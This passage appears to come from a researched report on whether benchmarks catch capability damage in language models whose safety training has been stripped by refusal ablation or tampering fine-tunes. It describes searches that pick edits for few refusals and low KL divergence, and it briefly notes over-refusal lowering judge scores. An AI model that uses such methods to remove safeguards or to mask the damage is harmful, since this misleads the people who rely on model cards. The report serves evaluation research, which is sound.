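| Measure | Correlation with change in capability | 95% interval |
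|---|---|---|
| First-token KL divergence | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.24 |
| Teacher-forced divergence | −0.48 | −0.66 to −0.24 |

The correlation of −0.03 may be this weak partly because Young chose only models with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities barely varies. If the set had included models with a divergence of 5, many of them would probably have been badly damaged and the correlation would have been stronger. The result does show that first-token divergence gives no useful indication of which models are damaged among those within the limit, and somebody reading a low KL divergence on a model card is looking at a model from that group.

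Teacher-forced divergence did better than first-token divergence, and an obvious reason is that it covered more text. For Gemma-4-31B, it covered about 142,000 tokens of the original model's answers, while first-token divergence covered 100. The two measures also used different prompts, so comparing their correlations doesn't isolate the effect of measuring beyond the first token. Among the 42 main models alone, the correlation for teacher-forced divergence was −0.39.

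First-token KL divergence can be very misleading. For example, one of the controls, an additional edit of Gemma-4-31B outside the main 42, had a first-token KL divergence of 0.061, well within the limit.

| Test | Original | Change after the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 92.7% | −53.0 |
| MBPP | 71.4% | −33.6 |
| IFEval | 91.5% | −10.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.6% | −9.7 |

The average loss over all five tests was 21.4 points, so GSM8K, the fifth, moved by less than a point. In Young's earlier study, mathematics scores fell while MMLU held steady, so damage won't necessarily show up on the same tests each time. The MMLU-Pro score fell by just over a tenth of its starting value, so a rule like TamperBench's would have narrowly rejected this model. Some of the programming loss could be format drift, since a grader can only run code it can extract. Even so, a user would want to know about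 a change that large, and the first-token figure did not reflect it.

The next table compares this model with five others from the study. The letters only distinguish different edits of the same original model, and A is the control just described.

| Edited model | First-token KL | Teacher-forced divergence | Mean change (points) | Largest loss on one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, A | 0.061 | 0.128 | −21.4 | −53.0, HumanEval |
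| Gemma-4-31B, B | 0.069 | 0.007 | −0.5 | −1.8, HumanEval |
| Gemma-4-31B, C | 0.085 | 0.279 | −2.2 | −6.7, HumanEval |
| OLMo-2-32B, A | 0.085 | 0.196 | −8.1 | −19.2, MBPP |
| OLMo-2-32B, B | 0.049 | 0.055 | −4.2 | −13.2, MBPP |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.099 | 0.161 | +0.2 | −2.2, GSM8K |

The first two rows have nearly the same first-token KL divergence. Teacher-forced divergence clearly separates them, but it misranks other versions. The third Gemma-4-31B version has more than twice the divergence of the first but lost about a tenth as much. The Gemma-2-27B version has a divergence of 0.161 and lost nothing on average. No threshold on this measure would separate the harmless edits in the table from the harmful ones.

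The second OLMo version had the largest average loss of the 42 main models, 4.2 points. Its MBPP score fell much more, from 44.0% to 30.8%, a loss of almost a third.

KL divergence can also be misleadingly high. Young re-measured five edited copies of Gemma-2-27B and found first-token divergences between 0.40 and 0.49, several times the limit. A line was missing from a configuration file, so the software ran the edited copies with a slightly different calculation from the original. Restoring the line, without changing the weights, lowered the divergences to between 0.067 and 0.106. A surprisingly high divergence is therefore a reason to check first that both models ran in the same way.

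### Distance and direction

KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions have shifted from the original's, and they can shift without the model getting worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL divergence with scores on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use for 28 compressed versions of a general-purpose Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model. It averaged the divergence over all the tokens of a standard text. Across all versions of each model, the correlation was strong, at −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, it was 0.00 and −0.24, neither significantly different from zero. The result was much the same for 14 variants of the measure, including perplexity, longer passages and text made up only of replies.

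Their explanation is that KL divergence follows the total number of changed answers, both gains and losses. Among the near-original Qwen versions, its correlation with that total was 0.94. The score depends instead on the balance between gains and losses, which was only weakly related to KL divergence until the damage was severe. In badly damaged models, most changes are losses, which is why KL divergence works well on them.

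Nikolić and colleagues chose their cutoff for "close to the original" partly because the correlation was not significant below it, which makes the finding somewhat circular. They repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circularity, but the remaining models' scores hardly differ, so chance would obscure any correlation. The groups were also small, with 16 to 22 models each. A more direct test used KL divergence to pick the better of two compressed models on individual programming problems that only one of them solved. The model with the lower divergence was the one that solved the problem 42% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

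A very low KL divergence may still be good evidence that a model is otherwise unchanged when the alteration is a general disturbance. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) disturbed models by increasing amounts and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. Every model kept its original accuracy while KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and beyond that point accuracy fell roughly linearly. Young's limit was ten times higher and applied to only one token per reply, and a search had picked the edits partly because they scored low on that same measure.

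### When the measure is also the target

The people who make stripped models often use first-token KL divergence to choose which version to keep. For example, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) discarded candidate interventions with a high first-token divergence to preserve the models' general performance. This is a sensible way to reject obviously damaged models. The automated search in Young's study went further and looked for edits that combined few refusals with a low first-token divergence.

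Low first-token divergence is weaker evidence that a model is otherwise unchanged when edits have been selected this way. Without such selection, a strong edit tends to disturb the first token and everything after it, so a small disturbance at the first token is some evidence of a small disturbance later. A search that rewards low first-token divergence can find an edit that does little harm anywhere, or one whose harm falls outside what the measure covers, and the figure can be equally low for both. Given the first two Gemma-4-31B versions in the table, a search using first-token divergence alone would choose the one at 0.061, which lost 21.4 points, over the one at 0.069, which lost half a point.

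A search over many candidates can also favour one that scored well by luck, but this was a minor problem for KL divergence in Young's study. When Young remeasured 46 of the finished models, the typical change was only 0.0003. Four came out slightly over the limit, at 0.103 to 0.107, including the third Gemma-4-31B version in the table. The original measurements were therefore mostly accurate, and a model card for the badly damaged Gemma-4-31B could truthfully have reported a divergence well under 0.1.

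For the same reason, reporting the KL divergence afterwards adds very little. Every version selected with a limit of 0.1 has a divergence below 0.1, however else it has changed. A useful check must not be used to choose the version, and it should use other prompts and preferably test text the model generates. Young's capability tests played no part in that choice, which is how they revealed the drop in programming scores. A model card that cites a low KL divergence should at least state which prompts and tokens the figure covers, and whether the developers used it to choose the version they released.

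## Do MT-Bench and IFEval catch losses in conversation and instruction following?

MT-Bench and IFEval both grade text that the model writes, so they can reveal damage that letter probabilities and first-token KL divergence miss. But several of the evaluations described so far used neither test, and Young used IFEval but no conversational test. The two tests also cover only part of conversation and instruction following.

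### How MT-Bench grades a conversation

The judge model writes a short assessment of each reply before grading it. For the second turn, it is given the whole conversation but grades only the latest reply. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to give a single grade that takes into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

Averaging the 160 grades makes rare failures hard to see. Suppose a model gets 9 for every reply, but after its safety training is removed, it writes nonsense in eight of the 160, each graded 1. Its score falls from 9.0 to 8.6. The score could fall by the same amount if every reply became slightly worse. Users might not notice that slight decline, but few would tolerate nonsense in one of every twenty replies.

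*HonestLLM* (2024), which describes fine-tuning a model to be more honest, reports that MT-Bench fell from 7.7 to 7.3 while MMLU rose by 0.7%. The researchers suspected some bias in the judge's grading and considered the fall a reasonable trade-off. However, a fall of 0.4 is about two-thirds of the difference between the smallest and largest Llama 2 chat models. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) quotes official MT-Bench scores of 6.27 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 6.86 for the one with 70 billion.

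Good models also score near the top of the MT-Bench scale. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, and if a judge gives 9 or 10 to nearly every competent reply, a strong model can get somewhat worse without its score falling. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared how well several tests tell 20 leading models apart. On MT-Bench, only 22.6% of model pairs had scores with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test that the same researchers built from more demanding user requests. A stripped model usually resembles its original more closely than two leading models resemble each other, so MT-Bench is likely to have at least as much trouble telling it from the original.

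GPT-4 is a less reliable judge when the two models are close in quality. Its 85% agreement with human experts is an average over pairs of models. When Zheng and colleagues sorted those pairs by how far apart the models were, agreement ranged from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

Length can also sway a judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list that added no new information. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 8.7% of cases, but GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model did so in 91.3%. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used GPT-3.5 to grade MT-Bench answers. If removing safety training makes a model wordier, a judge like GPT-3.5 might give it a higher score for that.

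Judges can also accept wrong answers. On ten mathematics questions, each judged twice, GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference answer, it made this mistake in three.

Fewer refusals can raise a stripped model's MT-Bench score. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) describes an MT-Bench task that asks the model to pick out the names in a sentence. The original model first criticised the sentence's wording, and the judge marked it down for irrelevance. A version with fewer needless objections did the task and got a better grade. In the same study, merging models also maintained or raised the MT-Bench score while making the models much less safe. Such gains can hide losses. If four replies rise from 3 to 9 because the model no longer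 objects, 24 other replies can each lose a point without changing the average.

Having a judge compare two replies side by side may reveal changes that grading each reply separately misses. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports such a case, though the fine-tuning was meant to make the model resist manipulation, not to remove its safety training. MT-Bench scores did not differ significantly between the original and fine-tuned models, either overall or in any category. But the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists in normal conversation, and judge models preferred the original's replies when they compared ordinary replies from the two. The judges may partly have been favoring lists, so it isn't clear that the change MT-Bench missed made the model less useful.

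### What IFEval's program can check

IFEval checks replies with short programs, so its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 25 types of instruction, including using or avoiding certain words, writing a given number of sentences or paragraphs, replying in a given language, producing valid JSON (a standard data format) and ending with an exact phrase. Each prompt combines a task with one to three of these instructions. The benchmark leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody can say exactly when a reply satisfies them.

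The program checks only these instructions. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and asks for the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a reply passes even if it names the wrong person or leaves out the year. Even a broken model can pass some items, since fifty repetitions of "the" would satisfy a ban on commas, a requirement for lower case and a limit of 100 words.

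The invented examples below show how close an instruction can come to what a user wants and still leave most of it unchecked.

| IFEval can check | IFEval can't check |
|---|---|
| Use fewer than 100 words | Keep it short but leave out nothing important |
| Mention "refund" twice | Explain the refund rules correctly |
| Reply in JSON | Put the right values in the JSON |
| Write three paragraphs | Write for someone who is new to the subject |

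IFEval is also single-turn, so it can't show whether a model still follows an instruction five messages later. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most tests of this type centre on English.

An "IFEval score" can be any of four numbers. An evaluator can count the individual instructions a model followed, or only the prompts in which it followed all of them. Either count can be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the reply as written, while loose scoring also accepts a reply that passes after bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line are removed, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't make it fail. In the original paper, GPT-4's results for the same replies ranged from 76.9% (whole prompts, strict) to 85.4% (single instructions, loose). Any comparison of a stripped model with its original therefore has to use the same score for both.

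Leading models score close to the maximum on IFEval too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a best score of 92.1%. It then introduces a harder version, which gives a model credit only if it also handles close variants of the same prompt, with different wording or slightly different constraints. On this version, the top model dropped to 71.0%, and the weakest dropped from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking changed as well, with one model falling from 84.3% to 61.6% and another from 87.4% to 56.7%. A model stripped of its safety training could similarly become less consistent but keep its IFEval score, because IFEval tries each prompt in only one wording.

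Within these limits, IFEval does detect losses that tests of knowledge and mathematics miss. *System X* (2026) reports that a very small Qwen3 model, fine-tuned but not stripped, fell from 55.5% to 45.0% accuracy on a sample of 200 IFEval prompts. The fine-tuned version failed 27 prompts that the original had passed and passed only six that the original had failed, a difference well beyond chance. Its score fell by 2.4 points on GSM8K and rose by 2.3 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on carefully selected examples improved knowledge and the quality of answers but not IFEval scores, so writing good answers and obeying exact constraints are at least partly separate abilities.

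### TamperBench's case for a single score

The broadest evidence on removal by fine-tuning comes from TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues applied nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters in the main experiments. Some were base models, which have had no chat training. Others were chat models, including five versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Eight of the attacks train the model further on harmful or harmless examples, and one disturbs its internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

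The researchers ran an automated search over 40 configurations for each model and each form of fine-tuning. They then picked the version that answered harmful requests most fully among those whose MMLU-Pro score stayed within 10% of its starting value. Their toolkit can also run IFEval, MT-Bench and tests of mathematics, programming and biology, but the main experiments relied on a 560-question sample of MMLU-Pro.

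This selection raises the same concern as choosing edits by their KL divergence. The search discards versions that do badly on MMLU-Pro, but it can still keep ones that have become poor at conversation. The selected versions' MMLU-Pro scores are therefore weak evidence about their other abilities unless scores on the different tests are correlated.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether MT-Bench and IFEval catch losses in conversation and instruction following, using 48 model-attack pairs (six models, each with eight forms of tampering). They measured how much each score changed for each pair, then compared the rankings of these changes using Spearman correlation. Changes in MMLU-Pro had correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with changes in MT-Bench, two programming tests, a mathematics test and a test of hazardous knowledge. Changes in IFEval and MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.92.

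The correlations with MMLU-Pro are moderate. Squaring them shows that one ranking accounts for between 21% and 48% of the variation in the other. A large fall on MMLU-Pro makes a large fall on MT-Bench more likely, but only roughly indicates its size. The correlation of 0.92 between MT-Bench and IFEval corresponds to 85%, which is surprisingly high given that MT-Bench uses a judge to grade quality and IFEval uses a program that counts words. One possible explanation is that tampering sometimes makes a model ignore the user's request, which lowers its scores on both tests. This lowers MMLU-Pro scores less because the task hardly changes from one question to the next.

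MMLU-Pro partly tests instruction following, because a model that names the right option without giving its letter gets no credit. This could explain some of its overlap with IFEval, but Hossain and colleagues' conclusions hardly changed when they regraded answers with a language model.

MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more in 28 of the 48 pairs. Of those 28, between 22 and 25 pairs, depending on the test, also showed a fall of at least 10% on IFEval, MT-Bench, the mathematics test or one of the programming tests. This is the 79% to 89% overlap given in the first section. Scores on MBPP, the other programming test, tended to move in the same direction but by less, and scores on LAB-Bench, a biology test, were unrelated.

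These results are more useful for recognising a badly damaged model than for judging one that stays within the 10% limit. Of the 48 pairs, 28 lost 10% or more on MMLU-Pro, so the 10% rule would reject most of them. As with KL divergence, the correlations may be much weaker among models close to their originals, which are the ones people describe as having kept their capabilities.

A 10% threshold is also very coarse for MT-Bench. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scores 6.86 and the 7-billion-parameter one scores 6.27, which is 8.6% lower, so even replacing the large model with the small one would not count as a fall.

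### Losses that MMLU-Pro could miss

As noted in the first section, the 79% to 89% figure covers only cases where MMLU-Pro scores fell. Hossain and colleagues don't report how often scores on another test fell when MMLU-Pro scores didn't.

The missing figure could make a big difference. In the invented table below, each case has 48 pairs, and MMLU-Pro falls in 28 of them. IFEval also falls in 24 of those 28 (86%), which is within the published range. The cases differ only in the 20 pairs where MMLU-Pro does not fall.

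| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro falls, IFEval falls | 24 | 24 |
| MMLU-Pro falls, IFEval holds | 4 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro holds, IFEval falls | 1 | 10 |
| MMLU-Pro holds, IFEval holds | 19 | 10 |
| **Share of IFEval losses that MMLU-Pro misses** | 1 of 25 (4%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| **Chance of an IFEval loss when MMLU-Pro holds** | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

In case 1, an unchanged MMLU-Pro score is good evidence that instruction following has survived, but in case 2 it predicts this no better than chance. If a paper reported only the 86%, readers couldn't tell which case applied.

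The published correlations narrow this down a little. Correlating "falls" and "holds" in the invented table gives about 0.80 in case 1 and 0.39 in case 2, and Hossain and colleagues' figures of 0.46 to 0.69 lie between the two. The comparison is rough because they correlated the sizes of the changes rather than just whether scores fell or held, but correlations of that strength could occur even if the benchmarks missed a good number of losses.

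There is some direct evidence that MMLU can miss a loss in mathematics after fine-tuning removes a model's safety training. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 58.0% to 57.5% on MMLU, but from 76.0% to 67.6% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter version gained two points on MMLU and lost 4.6 on GSM8K. The researchers used shortened tests, so chance may account for much of these differences. They described the results as a measure of helpfulness, but they used neither MT-Bench nor IFEval.

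The stripped versions of Gemma 4 12B that Abliterlitics compared look more like case 1, since those that held up on MMLU-Pro also held up on IFEval. But only two of them came from fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues consider several benchmarks defensible stand-ins for general ability: MMLU-Pro, IFEval, MT-Bench, and the mathematics and programming tests whose scores fell along with MMLU-Pro's. They say that combining several is most robust. Their correlations suggest that IFEval and MT-Bench largely duplicate each other under tampering but are only moderately related to MMLU-Pro, so an evaluator who already has MMLU-Pro would learn a lot by adding either one. IFEval is cheaper to run because it needs no judge, while MT-Bench has the advantage of testing a second turn.

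### Conversations that take more than two turns

MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, and the second usually contains a complete request of its own, such as rewriting the previous reply. Real users often reveal what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*.

They took problems from existing tests and split each one into pieces. The baker's problem from the first section might become "How many rolls does the baker have left?", followed in later messages by "There were six trays", "Each tray held 12" and "The baker sold 50." A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the tested model also received the original problem in one message, and all the pieces together as a bulleted list. The list showed whether splitting and rewording the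 problem had made it harder.

Across 15 models and six writing and programming tasks, average performance was about 90% when the model got all the information at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete solution too early, and then keep it when new information contradicted it.

Laban and colleagues separated a model's aptitude, how well it does in its best attempts at a task, from its unreliability, the gap between its best and worst attempts. Aptitude fell slightly in the longer conversations, while unreliability rose a great deal. The more capable models were also more reliable when given the task in a single message, but all the models were very unreliable in conversation.

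Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred of the simulated conversations and found that errors by the simulated user or the automatic grading had disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. They think models would probably do worse in real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and never went off topic.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance drops in multi-turn conversation but dispute the explanation. They argue that the model misjudges what the user means, and that its underlying abilities are intact. A method they designed to correct these misunderstandings recovered much of the lost performance. The distinction would matter to someone assessing the risk of a model whose safety training has been removed, because a determined user can avoid a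 misunderstanding by putting the whole request in one message but can't restore a skill the model has lost.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found a related weakness in 17 models on three sets of medical questions. They presented the possible answers over several turns instead of all at once, and tested whether a model would stick with a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and whether it would keep declining to choose while only wrong answers were on offer. Spreading out the options reduced success on these tests by up to 30% on average, and by 65% in some models. Models that had at first declined to answer often switched when the user made a suggestion, about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

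These weaknesses involve behaviour that stripping might affect. A model does better in a long conversation if it sometimes asks a question, waits for more information or declines to guess. Stripping makes a model answer requests it would otherwise have declined. If it also made the model quicker to answer harmless but incomplete requests, the damage would show up mainly in conversation, and tests that supply all the information in one message could miss it. This is only a hypothesis, and stripping might equally make no difference or help a model that used to object too often.

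There seems to be no published comparison of a stripped model with its original in conversations longer than MT-Bench's two turns, for either refusal ablation or removal by fine-tuning. Good single-turn scores on a model card give little reason to assume that stripping has no effect on longer conversations. In *TurnWise* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations raised a multi-turn score by up to 12.8 points while IFEval and MMLU scores fell, so the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions.

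The closest thing to a direct test restores weakened safety instead of removing it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) applies a repair method to Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models fine-tuned for finance or medicine. The paper evaluates them on *MultiChallenge* (2025), a multi-turn test in which a judge model answers a specific question about each reply. *MultiChallenge* tests whether a model remembers earlier details, stays consistent, keeps to earlier instructions and revises a text reliably. The table shows two of the four scores, in percent, before and after the repair.

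| Fine-tuned model | Keeping to instructions | Revising a text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 29.41 → 13.04 | 0.00 → 5.00 |
| Llama 2, finance | 14.49 → 5.80 | 14.63 → 9.76 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 10.14 → 23.53 | 4.88 → 4.88 |
| Llama 2, medicine | 17.39 → 20.59 | 9.76 → 0.00 |

The changes have no consistent direction, and the researchers caution that the low starting scores limit the conclusions. A model that already fails nine conversations in ten can't score much lower. The test conversations may also be few. Scores of 4.88%, 9.76% and 14.63% match two, four and six successes in 41 conversations, so the fall from 9.76% to zero may reflect only four conversations. MultiChallenge was hard for leading models when it came out, so it is poorly suited to detecting damage in small, old ones.

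Laban and colleagues' design would be a better test for stripped models. An evaluator could give the original and stripped versions the same problems, once in a single message and once in pieces spread over several messages. If the stripped version did worse only when the problems came in pieces, that would suggest a loss specific to conversation. A program can check the answers to most of the tasks, so a judge's bias toward long replies would have little effect on the result.

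## Does damage appear in long answers and extended reasoning?

An MMLU answer is one letter and most MT-Bench replies fit on a page, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. A loss of reliability too small for short tests to detect can ruin a long task, as in the 100-step example in the first section. Nearly all the evidence on damage in long outputs comes from refusal ablation. Some of it shows clear losses, and in the clearest cases the model often fails to reach an answer.

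### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of long reasoning of falling into a loop, where it repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets stuck within $n$ steps is $1 - 0.999^n$. The last column of the table shows the chance of getting stuck if an alteration doubles the chance per step to 0.2%.

| Steps | 0.1% per step | 0.2% per step |
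|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% |

If any error fails the task and errors are independent, doubling the error rate per step from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers the success rate on a ten-step task by about one percentage point, which most tests are too small to detect. The drop on a 1,000-step task is about 23 points.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task a model can manage. If it gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

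$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $p = 0.999$, the model gets through about 693 steps half the time. At $p = 0.998$, it gets through about 346.

They then tried a deliberately easy task on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The model is given a list of words, each with a number, and on every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown little difference between them. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time.

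Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and found that the more of them a model saw, the more mistakes it made afterwards. If removing safety training added a few early errors, more would follow, and the simple calculation would understate the damage. Earlier errors had little effect on models that reasoned before answering.

The calculation can also overstate the damage. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster on a few important tokens, that most other tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, and that models often correct themselves partway through. If so, multiplying a constant error rate by the length of the output would predict far too many failures.

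Loops are more common on some problems than on others. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if it repeated the same passage at least 20 times. One small model looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest. If half the problems in the example above carried a 0.2% risk per step and the other half carried none, the average risk would still be 0.1%, but 43% of 1,000-step attempts would get stuck, compared with 63% when every problem carries the same risk.

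Pipis and colleagues also give a reason why a slightly worse model might loop more. Suppose good reasoning makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. A model that can't distinguish the right next step from nine other plausible ones spreads the 70% over all ten, giving each 7%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most probable single move. A model that always picks the most probable move will restate the fact, then face the same choice and restate it again. Each repetition also makes another more probable. Choosing tokens more randomly (at a higher "temperature") gets most models out of such loops, but their responses are still longer than necessary.

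Editing a model's weights could cause loops in this way if the edit made the model worse at determining the next step. This is a guess, since Pipis and colleagues did not study models whose safety training had been removed, but it would explain why damage might appear more as missing answers than as wrong ones.

### Reasoning tests after refusal ablation

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) is the most direct test of extended reasoning. It applied refusal ablation to four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and compared their scores before and after on three harmless benchmarks: the 2025 AIME, GPQA Diamond (the most carefully checked part of GPQA) and BBEH Mini (a short version of BBH's harder successor). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the starting value, which would be 3 to 18 points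 for a model that began at 60%.

Arditi also led the earlier study of 13 chat models, in which MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed. In the later study, he and his co-authors call the degradation "non-negligible" and suggest that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

The individual figures are imprecise. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so if a model solves 15 before the edit and 12 afterwards, a difference of three problems lowers its score by a fifth. The direction of the results is better evidence than their size. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more falls out of twelve would happen about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because three tests of the same model are not independent.

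Long reasoning may not have caused the losses, since these tests are also much harder than MMLU and the models are a different kind from the earlier ones. Running the same models on the same questions with reasoning switched off would help separate these explanations.

Yamaguchi and colleagues counted how often the models failed to finish their reasoning on 24 harmful prompts that all four had refused before ablation. With the form of ablation used for the benchmarks, the rate rose by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, to at most 4.1%. Another form raised gpt-oss-20b's rate from 2.4% to 39.9%, with some of its reasoning looping endlessly or turning into gibberish, but left the other three models at 1.4% or less. Part of the increase may be due to the choice of prompts, since a model that refuses can stop after a few lines and one that doesn't has much more to write. If the low rates also held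 on AIME and GPQA, unfinished reasoning would explain only a small part of the larger losses there. But the rates could be higher on those benchmarks, because their problems are hard and hard problems tend to produce loops.

### Right when it finishes

The comparison of twelve stripped versions of Gemma 4 12B has much better data on missing answers, because Abliterlitics ran all 1,319 GSM8K problems with reasoning switched on and reported unfinished responses separately. In the table, A to D are the four versions with the most unfinished responses, all made by editing weights.

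| Version | Score on all problems | Unfinished | Score on finished problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| A | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| B | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| C | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% |
| D | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| Other eight | 80.6–83.4% | 6.9–8.6% | 87.8–90.6% |

Eight of the twelve versions, including both made by fine-tuning, finished about as often and scored about as well as the original. Refusal ablation therefore doesn't necessarily cause this problem.

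Version A's score fell by 15 points, but on the problems it finished, it scored within a point of the original. Abliterlitics attributes the drop to "reasoning-loop failure, not capability loss" and treats the score on finished problems as the true measure of capability for reasoning models whose safety training has been removed.

Reporting the three numbers separately is an improvement on a single score, and it rules out the explanation that version A has become bad at school arithmetic across the board. But concluding that its ability is intact requires an assumption about the 317 problems it didn't finish. It got 882 problems right, so its score with every response finished could be anywhere from 66.9%, if it failed all 317, to 90.9%, if it solved them all. The original left 100 problems unfinished, so its score could be anywhere from 82.0% to 89.5%. To match even the low end of that range,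 version A would have to solve 199 of its unfinished problems, or 63%. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these totals which model would do better if both always finished.

Abliterlitics' reading is correct if the unfinished problems are about as difficult as the finished ones. The AIME results of Pipis and colleagues suggest the unfinished ones are probably harder. If so, a model can get worse at every kind of problem while its score on finished problems stays the same, as in this invented example with 800 easy problems and 200 hard ones.

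| | Original: finished | Original: right | Stripped: finished | Stripped: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 (95%) | 750 | 690 (92%) |
| Hard | 150 | 90 (60%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| **Total** | 950 | 850 (89.5%) | 800 | 715 (89.4%) |

Among the problems it finishes, the stripped model is less accurate on both the easy and the hard ones. Its overall accuracy barely changes because it leaves most of the hard problems unfinished, and unfinished problems aren't counted.

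There is some sign of this in the real figures. If the stripped versions kept their skill and mostly got stuck on hard problems, their scores on finished problems should have risen, because those problems would be easier on average. Version B left more than a third of the problems unfinished, yet its score on the rest fell by 2.7 points. Either loops are about as common on easy problems as on hard ones, or the finished problems were easier and the true loss of accuracy is larger than 2.7 points. The first explanation is more plausible on GSM8K than it would be on AIME, because GSM8K is easy for a model like this.

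Results on the other benchmarks suggest that version A did lose some capability. It also lost 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 8.1 on GPQA, where it generated no text and so couldn't loop. Version B lost less than 3 points on the GSM8K problems it finished, but 22.4 on MMLU-Pro. The description "not capability loss" therefore applies at most to school mathematics.

A model that often gets stuck before answering is less useful, even if it still has the skill to solve the problem. How much less useful depends on whether retrying works. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of getting stuck, only 1.4% of problems would remain unanswered after three attempts. If the model gets stuck on the same problems every time, retrying doesn't help. Someone assessing misuse risk would want to know which is true before treating a high rate of unfinished responses as a safeguard.

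### Finding out why an answer is missing

A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models finished. Version A and its original must share between 902 and 1,002 such problems, and the comparison could be made from the saved outputs. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar comparison in research on storytelling. Switching off some internal features of a Gemma model raised the share of degenerate outputs from 2.1% to 12.7%, so the researchers repeated their comparisons without the prompts on which either output was degenerate. That left 770 of 900 prompts, and the effects under study changed by at most 0.11 on a five-point scale.

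This removes the difference in the mix of problems, but it gives no information about the problems that one model never finished. The evaluator has to run the models again on those.

Varying the length limit could show whether version A is looping or only slower. If it is only slower, a higher limit will let it finish and its score will climb towards the original's, whereas a looping model will fill the extra room with more repetition. Abliterlitics doesn't state the limit used for GSM8K, so it's hard to tell how many of the 317 responses were merely long. The limit can matter a great deal, as the developer Afana found in *I Raised Gemma 4's Token Cap. The Dense Model Stopped Refusing*. Afana had concluded that one unaltered Gemma 4 model did badly at answering from supplied documents, but its hidden reasoning had been using up a 400-token allowance before the visible reply was complete.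 When Afana raised the limit to 4,096, the model recovered in all six test scenarios.

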